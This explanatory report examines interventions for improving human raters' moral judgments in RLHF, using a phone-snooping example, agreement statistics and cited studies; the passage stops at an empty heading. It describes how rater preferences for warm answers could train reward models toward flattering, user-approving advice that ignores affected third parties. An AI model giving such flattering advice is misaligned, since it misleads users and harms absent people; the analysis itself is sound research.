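# Interventions to Improve Moral Feedback from Human Raters

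## What do raters judge, and what is each intervention meant to repair?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company pays raters to compare an AI language model's answers, then trains the model to be more likely to produce the sort of answer they favoured. Many of these comparisons concern style or accuracy, but others involve a moral question, such as what one person owes another. The model's later advice on moral questions depends partly on how well the raters judged. Companies and researchers try to improve these judgments by asking raters for written reasons, giving them more time, letting them discuss a case, hiring specialists, providing a rubric (written criteria, often with weights), or showing raters an AI model's comments on the answer. It is an open question whether each of these interventions makes raters better at telling morally good answers from bad ones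 or only makes them agree more often.

Suppose a user writes that his partner has grown distant and that he knows the passcode to her phone, and asks whether he should read her messages while she sleeps. A rater compares two answers and picks one. The warm answer says that his feelings are valid, that he deserves the truth and that he should trust his gut. The plain answer is less sympathetic. It says that she has not agreed to this and would probably mind, and suggests telling her what is worrying him. The warm answer is nicer to receive, but only the plain one takes his partner into account.

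### From a verdict to a reward

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback into four steps. Raters rank a model's outputs. Developers combine the rankings when several people judged the same output. They then train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and use its scores to adjust the language model through reinforcement learning.

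OpenAI's InstructGPT is the classic case, now mostly of historical interest as a system but still unusually well documented. As *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Training adjusts the reward model's scores, written r, so that they predict the winners by this rule:

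P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If seven in ten raters prefer the warm answer, its best-fitting score is about 0.85 points higher than the other answer's. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts without human labels at this stage, so the reward model had to generalize from the raters' judgments to cases no rater had seen.

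A comparison doesn't record why the rater preferred the winning answer. A rater who liked the warm answer's tone and never thought of the partner produces the same data point as one who weighed the partner's privacy and decided that the user's worry mattered more. The feature that best predicts the wins carries over to the next question (may I look through a colleague's email?), and that feature could easily be approval of the user. Often there is no second opinion either. Each InstructGPT comparison was usually labeled by only one contractor, for reasons of cost.

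### Which question the rater answers

The instruction "pick the better answer" doesn't specify what makes an answer better. OpenAI's instructions asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and "harmless" included treating other people with kindness and respect as well as not giving bad real-world advice. For borderline cases, the contractors had a guiding question, "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". This question has raters take the user's point of view, and nothing in it prompts them to consider the partner.

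OpenAI also told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed the instructions might therefore have chosen the warm answer during training and the plain answer during evaluation. OpenAI had also tried asking whether an output was "potentially harmful", but stopped because the question required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

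Coyne mainly argues that developers rarely decide what role a rater's verdict plays. A rater may be extending the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time for, in which case a better verdict is one closer to what they would have said. She may be supplying evidence, either about a fact (is this advice harmful?) or about what her community believes. Or she may belong to a representative group with some authority to settle how the system should behave, in which case, within reason, there is no independent right answer for her to get wrong. Coyne places InstructGPT mostly under the first role, but thinks a contractor who reads "helpful, truthful, and harmless" could not tell whether to apply company policy, her own values or her community's.

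Moral discernment is the ability to tell morally better responses from worse ones for reasons that bear on the difference. This concept fits most naturally with treating ratings as evidence about a fact, because it assumes there is something about the phone question that a rater can see or miss.

### Six faults and their proposed repairs

Written rationales and extra time are both meant to improve quick judgments. Rationales are meant to make raters examine their first reaction. A rater who has to write down why the warmer answer is better may find that her only reason is that it sounds kinder, and look again. Extra time is meant for raters who rush through a long queue and may never reach, for example, a line about a partner's consent.

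There is decent evidence that unstable reactions get into the data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient, and that time pressure encourages snap judgements. They also reanalysed two datasets of ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, so the outcome depends heavily on who is counted, though this doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. In a smaller test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. Those comparisons concerned overall preference rather than morality, and neither result isolates the effect of haste.

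Deliberation among raters is meant to supply a view that one person missed. One rater thinks of the anxious user, another of the sleeping partner, and each may revise her verdict after they exchange reasons. Specialist raters are meant to repair a lack of knowledge. A couples counsellor may know how things tend to go once someone discovers that a partner has been reading her phone, while the average rater can only guess. Developers already hire this way for technical work. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code and fluency for other languages. The equivalent credential for the phone question is much less obvious.

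Rubrics are meant to keep raters from judging by their own private standards. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. The second rater will tend to prefer the warm answer consistently, so retesting her would not reveal the problem. A rubric might instead ask whether the answer considers absent people whom the advice affects. Raters can agree fairly well on questions that narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people who checked AI responses for one specified rubric violation at a time gave the same label in 88.9% of 90 comparisons. But no group judged the same responses without the rubric, so the result doesn't show how much of that agreement came from the rubric.

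AI critique is for flaws that the rater does not notice. Before giving her verdict, she reads a model-generated comment that the warm answer does not mention the partner's consent. She can check this against the text in a few seconds.

These faults overlap, and a rater could choose the warm answer because of any of them or without any of them. She might read both answers slowly, think hard about the partner, know plenty about relationships and still conclude that the user's suspicion justifies a look. If she is mistaken, it is not obvious that any of the six interventions would help.

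Direct experiments on the moral quality of AI responses are scarce, so much of the relevant evidence comes from moral psychology, which often uses sacrificial dilemmas. These are stories in which someone can save several people only by harming or killing one, for instance by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. A utilitarian judgement approves of the sacrifice because it leads to the better overall outcome, while a deontological judgement rejects it because it breaks a duty or violates a right, regardless of how many people it would save. Psychologists usually apply these labels to the verdict alone, and the person giving it may never have reasoned in either way. Neither verdict is agreed to be correct, so an intervention that moves people from one to the other has not necessarily improved their judgement.

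### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of whether raters see things alike is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that raters agree by luck too, and more often when one verdict is common. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs like the phone question, each picks the warm answer 80 times, and they give the same verdict on 74 pairs. Two people choosing at random at those rates would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, which is poor. If each rater had picked the warm answer only half the time, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48.

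Agreement also depends heavily on what raters are asked. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, had three annotators label 100 everyday dilemmas while preparing a test of AI models. In one dilemma, a teacher sees a colleague and close friend bullying students, and must either stay silent or report it. The annotators judged twice which action was right, first from the dilemma alone and then after reading a negative consequence of each option. Leaving ethics aside, they also marked which option was better for the person described, who in this example is the friend.

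| Question | Raw agreement between pairs of annotators | Kappa, all three |
|---|---|---|
| Which option benefits the person described? | 94–98% | 0.92 |
| Does the description cast that person as good, bad or neutral? | 83–89% | 0.71 |
| Which option is right, from the dilemma alone? | 65–68% | 0.32 |
| Which option is right, after reading the consequences? | 66–69% | 0.36 |

The annotators agreed almost unanimously on who stood to gain (the friend gains from silence) but still disagreed about what to do. Reading the consequences raised agreement only from 0.32 to 0.36, which is too small a change to rely on with three annotators, and they were judging dilemmas rather than AI responses. Still, raters would probably split in the same way on the phone question. Nearly everyone would recognise that the plain answer is better for the partner, but they would disagree about how much that should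 count.

Agreement on general preference data falls somewhere in between. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. If raters would agree about half the time by chance (a rough assumption, since ties were possible), these figures correspond to kappas of around 0.45 and 0.55. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between people on 300 sampled pairs was close to 80%.

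Some disagreement is not error, and a forced choice can make raters look further apart than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not, with three participants judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, two or more answers each won a majority, which Chua and colleagues interpret as consensus that choosing a single winner hides. But the 79% needs correcting for chance. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. The written justifications are better evidence, because Chua and colleagues found in them coherent local and practical reasons for answers that a single-winner rule would discard.

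Recent datasets report much higher agreement, though in at least one case much of it came from filtering. The 2025 Nvidia dataset has a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.890. For its predecessor, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five raters score each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The raw scores gave a weighted kappa of 0.489. The researchers then kept only the three most similar scores for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs with no overall winner raised it to 0.878.

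The developers wanted to remove noise, and no doubt they removed plenty. But the procedure can also raise agreement while making judgement worse. Suppose four raters score the phone question, with negative scores favouring the warm answer. Three give −2, −2 and −1. The fourth gives +3, because only she thought about the partner. The procedure discards her score, averages the other three and rounds the result to −2, so the pair enters training as a clear win for the warm answer.

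## How can better moral judgement be told from mere agreement?

A company that knew which answer in each pair was morally better could count how often its raters picked it. Usually it doesn't know, so it counts how often raters pick the same answer as each other and hopes that more agreement means better judgement. But raters can agree on most pairs and still often pick the worse answer.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

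Suppose a company has 100 pairs of answers (all numbers here are invented). In 70 pairs, one answer is obviously worse, perhaps because it insults the user. The other 30 are subtle, and as in the phone case, the more pleasing answer has the moral flaw. Assume for now that every pair has a right answer, that raters make mistakes independently, and that the better answer comes first half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%.

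At first each rater is right on 90% of the easy pairs and 50% of the subtle ones, so her accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability p, then

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

This gives 82% agreement on the easy pairs and 50% on the subtle ones, or 72% overall, with a kappa of 0.45. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed about as often.

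Now the company issues a guideline that rewards politeness. It helps a little on the easy pairs, where the ruder answer is usually worse, and raters get 95% of those right. On the subtle pairs it steers raters towards the flawed answer, and they get only 10% right. Agreement jumps to 88% and kappa to 0.76, while accuracy falls to 69.5%.

Another intervention, say a reminder to think about people who are absent from the conversation, raises accuracy on the subtle pairs to 70% and doesn't change it on the easy ones. Overall accuracy rises to 84%, but agreement rises only slightly, to 75%, and kappa to 0.50. Anyone comparing the two interventions on kappa alone would choose the guideline.

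| | Easy pairs right | Subtle pairs right | Accuracy | Agreement | Kappa | Accuracy, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90% | 50% | 78% | 72% | 0.45 | 84.4% |
| Politeness guideline | 95% | 10% | 69.5% | 88% | 0.76 | 70.2% |
| Reminder about absent people | 90% | 70% | 84% | 75% | 0.50 | 94.5% |

The formula gives the same agreement rate for p and 1 − p. Raters who wrongly choose the pleasing answer 90% of the time agree with one another exactly as often as raters who reject it 90% of the time. If the guideline had moved accuracy on the subtle pairs to 90% instead of 10%, overall accuracy would have been 93.5%, but agreement would still have been 88%. The agreement figure alone therefore cannot distinguish the two outcomes.

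Hiring more raters doesn't help either. A majority of five is right when at least three of them are, which happens with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five independent raters each have a probability p = 0.7 of being right, their majority is right about 84% of the time, so voting improves on the individual rater. At p = 0.1, the majority is right only about 1% of the time. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent voters is more accurate than its individual members if each is more likely right than wrong, and less accurate if each is more likely wrong. Under the politeness guideline, using five raters per pair would cost five times as much as using one and would almost always produce the wrong verdict on the subtle pairs.

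The reward model then learns from those verdicts. If raters pick the better answer in a subtle pair 50% of the time, the scoring rule in the previous section gives both answers equal scores. If they pick it 10% of the time, the flawed answer's best-fitting score is 2.2 points higher than the better one's. At 70%, the better answer's score is 0.85 higher. So the guideline turns a reward model that was uninformative on these pairs into one that pushes the language model towards the flaw.

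Assuming that raters err independently is optimistic, because real raters share habits. A shared taste for warmth would make their errors cluster even if no guideline encouraged warmth, and extra raters would then add less than the formula implies.

### Right by whose standard?

The example was based on the assumption that a verdict could be right. The meaning of "right" depends on why the company is asking raters, and it is quite different for each of Coyne's three roles (extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence, holding authority).

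If the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgement, the designers can test them against "gold" labels they write themselves and overrule anyone who departs from those. OpenAI did something like this for InstructGPT when it screened applicants partly on how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. If the designers want politeness above everything else, the guideline made raters better, and the accuracy column in the table was scored against the wrong answers. But Coyne notes that designers' preferences can refer to something beyond themselves. A designer may want raters to find the answer that is actually less harmful, whatever she would have guessed, and in that case the guideline was a mistake by her own standard.

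If raters supply evidence about a moral fact, the table is scored correctly, and the company should pick raters for their knowledge or judgement. Coyne also thinks that agreement is a fitting check under this model, because convergence suggests that raters are tracking something real. But raters can agree because they are all tracking politeness, so agreement is evidence that they share a standard but doesn't show which standard it is.

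Raters can also supply evidence about what their community thinks. Improvement then means a closer estimate of the spread of opinion, and high agreement may be a bad sign. If 60% of the community would fault the warm answer, two members picked at random should agree about it only 52% of the time. An intervention that raised their agreement to 88% would have badly distorted the estimate. For this purpose, Coyne recommends keeping the percentages instead of reducing them to a majority verdict.

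If raters hold authority, they act as a small legislature, and Coyne rules out both gold labels and agreement as checks on them. The procedure can still improve, by making the raters more representative of the public and by keeping designers from influencing their decisions. It seems natural to add that legislators should know what they are voting on. On that reading, pointing out that the warm answer never mentions the partner's consent could help a rater judge, but telling her which answer to prefer would make the decision for her.

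Companies often mix these roles. Coyne gives the example of Anthropic's 2022 work on training a helpful and harmless assistant. The researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, but they also kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which made the judgements they were paying for less independent. Coyne grants that this may have been necessary in practice.

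The phone question is probably best split in two. Whether an answer misdescribes the partner's position is a matter of evidence. But reasonable people may go on disagreeing about how much a worried man's suspicion should count against his partner's privacy, and Coyne thinks the evidence model is inappropriate when no independent standard settles a question. People who believe in moral facts will say that persistent disagreement doesn't show there is no standard.

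### The objection that there is nothing to measure

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, are much more sceptical. A benchmark combines a dataset with a metric, and the metric needs correct answers. They argue that ethics can't provide these answers, and that nobody can therefore build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical.

LaCroix and Luccioni also criticize researchers who had begun to use moral dilemmas as test questions. Philosophers devised the runaway-trolley cases to make people ask why killing one person to save five might be permissible when a bystander diverts the trolley onto a side track but seem wrong in the footbridge case. Scoring a system on whether it "passes" either case does not serve that purpose. LaCroix and Luccioni would have researchers talk about values instead of ethics, because researchers would then have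 to state which values they mean, and whose.

Their argument is about AI systems, but it applies equally to raters. If no verdict on the phone question is correct, "the raters improved" can only mean that they moved closer to somebody's values.

The usual answer is that some failings can be detected without any theory of moral truth. A rater who prefers whichever answer appears on the left, for example, isn't applying her own values, let alone the right ones, and even a relativist can accept this. Ghafouri and colleagues list several checks for such failings: giving a rater the same item weeks later, rewording it without changing its meaning, and swapping the order of the answers. These checks are needed because people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of 10% mortality, though the information is identical.

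Raters can also be tested on whether they notice factual flaws. The user in the phone case says that he knows his partner's passcode, but not that she gave it to him. If an answer reads "since she shared her passcode with you, she clearly has nothing to hide", it includes a morally relevant detail that the user never gave. A rater who doesn't notice is judging a different case from the one described, whatever their views on privacy.

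The reply works, but it shows less than its defenders might like. A rater could pass both tests by reading every line carefully and giving the same verdict every time, yet always side with the user because the user is the customer. So consistency and factual attention are necessary for moral discernment but far from sufficient. Testing for anything more requires at least a modest moral assumption, for instance that the partner's wishes matter. That assumption is much easier to defend than a complete moral theory or a verdict on the footbridge case.

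### Independent standards and their weaknesses

An independent standard is a way to judge a verdict's quality without relying on whether other raters agree with it. There are five plausible candidates.

**Planted flaws.** Researchers insert a flaw into a sound answer and see whether raters mark it down. Because they know where the flaw is, they can measure raters' accuracy directly, as the worked example did. They can also put the flaw in the more pleasing answer, where agreement is misleading. The main weakness is that researchers can plant only the flaws they have thought of. Raters who get better at noticing that an answer fails to mention consent may be no better at noticing condescension. Raters also learn what the test looks like and may start looking for inserted sentences instead of judging answers. When the flaw is moral rather than factual, the score depends on the researchers'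 own view that it is a flaw.

**Matched pairs** are two cases that differ in one feature. The rater's verdict should change between them if that feature matters morally, and otherwise stay the same.

Psychologists have written such cases for decades, and *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gathers many of them into a dataset of 206 stories from 24 experimental papers. Two experts tagged each story with the factors it contained and highlighted the relevant sentences. Then 25 people answered a yes-or-no question about each story, giving 5,150 responses. Only 62 of the stories, from four papers, are about whether an action was morally permissible, and they account for 1,550 of the responses. The other stories are about causation, such as whether Jane caused a computer to crash by logging on when it wasn't her turn.

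In one of the moral stories, an explosives expert sees a teenage boy about to accidentally set off a charge that would bring a skyscraper down on both of them and a crowd. The expert can stop him only by dropping a cinderblock on his head, which will kill him. The tags record that the boy's death is a means of saving the others rather than a side effect, that the expert uses personal force, and that the boy would have died anyway. Of the people asked, 72% thought the act was permissible. To test whether it matters that the boy would have died anyway, a researcher would move him out of the collapse's reach and change nothing else.

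Nie and colleagues estimate the influence of a factor by subtraction:

effect = (share answering "yes" when the feature is present) − (share answering "yes" when it is absent)

They average over all the stories, which come from different experiments, so a difference between "inevitable" and "avoidable" stories could partly reflect other differences between them. A strict matched pair avoids this problem.

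In the phone case, the method might use two variants. In the first, the user adds that he and his partner have agreed to read each other's messages whenever they like. The plain answer is now wrong, because it claims that she hasn't agreed, so a rater who cares about consent should switch to the warm answer. In the second, the original facts stay the same but the tones are swapped, so the advice to read the messages is brusque and the advice to talk to her is kind. A rater who cares about consent should stick with the advice to talk. A rater who simply likes warmth will stay with the warm answer in the first variant, but in the second will switch from the advice to read the messages to the advice to talk.

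The weakness of matched pairs is that someone must decide which features ought to matter. People generally find it less permissible to cause harm by personal force, such as pushing a man, than by pulling a lever, and philosophers and psychologists have long disputed whether this is insight or squeamishness. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that well-documented biases affect moral intuitions, and when they compare language models with people they report "agreement" rather than "accuracy" to avoid implying that more is better. They also found that on 29 of the 62 moral stories, between 40% and 60% of people answered "yes", so there was no clear human verdict to match. Matched pairs are most reliable for features that almost everyone considers irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, or that almost everyone considers relevant.

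**Response to arguments.** A discerning rater should respond more to good arguments against her verdict than to bad ones, so one test is to give her both kinds and compare how often she changes her mind. If she chose the warm answer, a strong argument might be that the partner hasn't agreed to have her phone searched while she sleeps and could find out. A weak one might be that lots of couples do this sort of thing anyway. Counting changes of mind without regard to the quality of the argument would be useless, since a rater who is easily swayed will change hers for any argument.

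This test comes closer than the others to the part of the definition about judging "for reasons that bear on the difference", but someone has to grade the arguments. Some defects are fairly neutral, such as a false premise, a conclusion that doesn't follow, or an appeal to something irrelevant. Beyond those, the grader's own moral views affect the grades. A rater who had already thought of the strong argument also has no reason to change her mind when she hears it again, so not moving doesn't necessarily show poor judgement.

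**Later endorsement.** Another option is to ask whether a rater still stands by her verdict after she has had time and seen the alternatives. *VariErr NLI* (2024) did this for a non-moral task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their labels, producing 1,933 label–explanation pairs. In a second round, each annotator saw every pair without names, including her own, and judged whether the explanation made sense for the label, which gave 7,732 judgements in total. An annotator who rejects her own earlier explanation has probably made a mistake, while one who accepts an explanation for a label she didn't choose is conceding that the item allows more than one reading.

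This test is attractive because the rater sets her own standard. It catches haste and carelessness, and it would also catch people who had no real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's classic 1964 study of public opinion, in which people asked the same political questions months apart often gave what looked like random answers. But a rater with a settled prejudice passes easily. A rater may also pass by endorsing her old verdict because admitting a mistake is unpleasant, although hiding the names should reduce that.

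**A specialist panel.** Finally, researchers can compare raters with people who have some claim to know better. This standard is the easiest to set up but perhaps the least independent, since a match with the panel is still agreement with other people. It is more than agreement only if there is a separate reason to trust the panel. There is such a reason to trust the couples counsellor about likely consequences, but less reason to trust her about how to weigh privacy against peace of mind. Even professional philosophers' verdicts can change with the order in which they see the cases.

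### Error, ambiguity and real differences of value

Any of these standards could show that raters disagree less because they judge better. Sometimes, though, disagreement is not a fault to remove.

Three hypothetical raters, Ann, Ben and Carla, choose the warm answer to the phone question, while most raters choose the plain one. Ann skimmed past the sentence about the partner's consent. Ben assumed that the couple share their passcodes and often use each other's phones, which the prompt doesn't specify. Carla read everything and made no unusual assumptions, but she thinks that someone who suspects an affair is entitled to find out. Ann made an error, Ben resolved an ambiguity differently, and Carla has different values, but the training data records the same choice for all three.

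*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) offers a practical way to separate such cases, based on a survey of research on labelling abusive comments. Some disagreement is reducible, meaning that it shrinks when raters get missing context, more time or relevant expertise. The rest is irreducible and persists however much they learn. Pointing to the sentence would probably change Ann's verdict, and a line about the couple's arrangements would settle Ben's, but neither would change Carla's.

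The survey sorts the causes into features of the raters, features of the text, unclear instructions and chance. Several carry over easily from abusive comments to AI answers. A quick reader may miss one short abusive passage in a long comment, much as Ann missed the sentence about consent. Raters may also invent their own version of the politeness guideline by looking for swear words instead of reading, and so overlook cruelty in polite language.

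Disagreement that remains after all this isn't necessarily a respectable difference of values. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sports fan who finds an insult to his own team toxic but not the same insult to a rival. More information won't change his judgement, but a matched pair that swaps the teams would reveal his bias. We should check Carla's judgement the same way, by asking her whether a woman who is suspicious of her partner may read his messages.

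Raters of ordinary preference data often disagree for reasons that have little to do with morality. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined comparisons on which raters had disagreed, 100 from each of two human preference datasets. Some prompts had two valid readings, and each answer addressed a different one. In other cases, raters had different tastes in length or formatting. Refusals were another common source of disagreement. An intervention that got raters to agree on how long an answer should be would raise kappa on such data without changing anyone's moral judgement.

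Several research groups have tried to use disagreement instead of suppressing it. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) computes a quality score for each worker, each item and each possible label. Every score starts at 1, and the method repeatedly recalculates each one, using the others as weights, until the scores settle. This is meant to avoid lowering workers' scores because an item is ambiguous, or lowering an item's score because workers were careless.

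This is more sensible than dropping whoever disagrees most, but a worker's score still measures how well she matches everyone else. If a perfect rater joined the group in the politeness guideline example, she would agree with a typical colleague only when the colleague was right, which is 69.5% of the time. Two typical colleagues agree with each other 88% of the time. The best rater would therefore look like the worst, and weighting wouldn't correct this because the weights also derive from agreement. The method does better if there are several such raters. Dumitrache and colleagues point out that comparing workers with one another can reveal groups who consistently think alike. A minority whose members keep agreeing with one another is probably not just careless, since careless raters wouldn't consistently give the same answers.

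*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full spread of opinion on moral questions. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It has 51,776 judgements, about 32 per dilemma, each with a written reason. Each dilemma gets a consensus score, from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity.

A person with two children asks whether it is all right not to pay for a brother's graduate school, though they could afford it. Some commenters reply that family comes first, and others that the children have the stronger claim. A majority label would record "wrong" or "right" and hide the disagreement. A consensus score alone wouldn't be enough either, since a badly written post could also produce an even split. Only the commenters' reasons show that they accept the same facts but rank two obligations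 differently.

The forum's commenters are hardly representative of the public, and they may have read one another's replies before writing their own, so the percentages shouldn't be treated as a survey of moral opinion. Still, the data shows what a system trained towards a single winning verdict might lose. Russo and colleagues compared the share of people who found each act acceptable with the share of language model answers that did. Even the best method, pooling several models, was off by 22 percentage points on average, and by about 30 on the dilemmas that divided people most, where models often settled on one dominant verdict.

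### The same verdict on different grounds

Raters who agree may also do so for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, measured this by asking people for both a verdict and its moral basis. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each of 500 short cases selected from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral test questions. For everyday wrongs, annotators who judged an act wrong also picked one or more of ten principles it violated, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth or keeping promises. They could pick from the same list in some cases about whether an excuse was reasonable.

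The annotators agreed on verdicts 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.755. To compare the principles they chose, the researchers used Jaccard overlap, which is the number of principles both people chose divided by the number either chose. If one person marks harm and disrespect, and another marks harm and dishonesty, they share one principle out of three, so their overlap is 0.33. The average overlap was 0.42 for everyday wrongs and 0.27 for excuses.

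The 88% and 42% figures are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't mean that half the agreement is an illusion. The two people in the example both saw harm, yet they score only 0.33. The verdict figure also covers all 500 cases, while the principles figure covers only some of them. Machidon and colleagues say low overlap needn't be a failure, because one act can be harmful, disrespectful and dishonest at once. Five annotators with a broadly Central European background are also a small group to generalise from.

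A fairer comparison comes from a question that allowed only one answer. Annotators chose whether each excuse described something impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong, and they agreed 63% of the time. In one case, someone who ought to pay cash at a toll booth says he needn't because he stole the car. All three annotators rejected the excuse. Two marked it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether one owes the toll, and the third chose a different category. All seven language models in the study also rejected the excuse, but they all marked it morally wrong, apparently because of the theft.

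The difference is harmless for the toll booth, but it matters when raters' verdicts have to carry over to new cases. Suppose two raters both choose the plain answer to the phone question, one because the partner hasn't consented and the other because the user would probably get caught. Asking them to name a principle might reveal this, although people's stated reasons are not always their real ones. A better test is to pair the story with a second version in which the partner will certainly never find out. The rater who was worried about getting caught then has no reason left to prefer the plain answer. Without such pairs in its training data, a reward model could fit both raters' verdicts equally well by rewarding respect for consent or caution about getting caught.

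## Does writing down reasons improve a moral verdict?

A rater who picks the plain answer to the phone question might add "his partner hasn't agreed to this". That sentence is a rationale, the reason a rater gives for a verdict. It could be useful in three ways. Writing it might make her reconsider and change her verdict. Someone else could read it and check whether it supports the verdict. Or a developer could train a model on the sentence as well as the choice, so that the model learns what made one answer better. Evidence that rationales are useful in one of these ways is little evidence that they are useful in the others. For example, a supervisor might find rationales very helpful for spotting careless work even if writing them never improved anyone's judgment.

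### Rationales in a task with known answers

The clearest evidence that rationales can improve verdicts comes from a non-moral task, deciding whether a web page is relevant to a search. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues gave this task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same experiments in more detail.

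In the standard version of the task, each worker read what somebody wanted to find, opened a web page and chose one of four labels, from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant". In the rationale version, the worker also had to support the label by copying two or three sentences from the page. In a third version, reviewers saw the first worker's label and excerpt, and could keep or change the label. The researchers collected five judgements on each of 700 pages in each version, or 10,500 judgements in total.

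They scored these against labels from the Text Retrieval Conference, a research programme in which trusted assessors judge search results. Some pages might have changed since the assessors saw them, so one of the researchers judged 200 pages without looking at the existing labels. His relevance verdicts matched the labels 95% of the time.

| Version | Accuracy, one worker | Accuracy, majority of five | Kappa between workers |
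|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 65% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Label and excerpt | 80% | 92% | 0.79 |

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated these figures, so the improvement came from just asking for them. Agreement and accuracy both rose, but the researchers needed the assessors' labels to know that the extra agreement was on the right answers.

The exact size of the gain is doubtful because the reported figures are inconsistent. If each worker is right 65% of the time and a majority of five is right 84% of the time, the five can't agree often enough to give a kappa above about 0.43, but the reported kappa is 0.61. The figures for the rationale version have the same problem. The direction of the effect looks more secure, since all the measures moved the same way and a smaller pilot showed similar trends.

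Kutlu and colleagues suggest two explanations. A worker who only has to click a label can easily click at random, but finding a believable excerpt for a random label takes about as much effort as doing the job properly. Workers also know that someone could check the excerpt. Both explanations are mainly about carelessness and cheating, and neither requires workers to have reasoned better.

The two versions may also have attracted different workers. Both paid five cents, so workers who wanted quick money may have avoided the one that asked for excerpts. Kutlu and colleagues accept that equal pay could have distorted the comparison. They checked whether experience explained the gap, using the 43% of the data that remained after the rest was later lost. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks were 63% accurate without excerpts and 78.5% accurate with them, and the figures for newer workers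 were 61.5% and 74.7%. Experience therefore doesn't explain the gain, though a difference in conscientiousness still might.

Newcomers took noticeably longer when they had to supply an excerpt. The difference almost disappeared with practice, and experienced workers averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. Only about 8% of workers became that experienced, but they did roughly half of the work. The extra time also depends on what raters have to supply. Kutlu and colleagues report that when Zaidan and colleagues (2007) asked people to highlight all the important phrases in film reviews, the job took twice as long.

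Asking for free-text reasons has worked less well. Kutlu and colleagues describe an image-labelling study by Chang and colleagues (2017), in which asking workers to justify their labels in their own words did not by itself raise accuracy. Drapeau and colleagues (2016) raised accuracy by asking workers for a justification and then showing them an argument for the opposite answer, but spending the same money on more workers raised it more.

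### What changes when the question is moral

An excerpt can't prove that something is missing from a page. Workers who thought a page was irrelevant ran into this problem, and some typed "N/A" as their rationale. The main fault of the warm answer is also an omission, since it never mentions the partner's consent. A rater could quote "trust your gut", but that wouldn't convey her objection. She would have to explain it in her own words, and rationales of that kind have the weaker record.

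It is also harder to find a reliable standard for moral verdicts than for relevance. Relevance is hard enough to define that trained assessors often disagree, but they can at least ask the simpler question of whether a page is about the right topic. Even so, in the researchers' pilot, the workers and one of the researchers agreed with one another but disagreed with the official labels for that set of pages. Nobody could work out why, so the researchers used a different set for the main study. If raters and a panel of ethicists disagreed like this about the phone question, there would be no more reliable set of labels to switch to. Kutlu and colleagues think they might have found the cause if the official labels had come with reasons, and reasons from the panel might help in the same way.

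Part of the result probably carries over. In the earlier example of three raters who chose the warm answer, Ann had skimmed the sentence about consent. If she had to quote the part of each answer that mattered most, she would probably read more carefully. But Carla read everything and thinks a suspicious partner is entitled to look. She could quote a good excerpt without changing her mind.

### Thinking about reasons before a moral verdict

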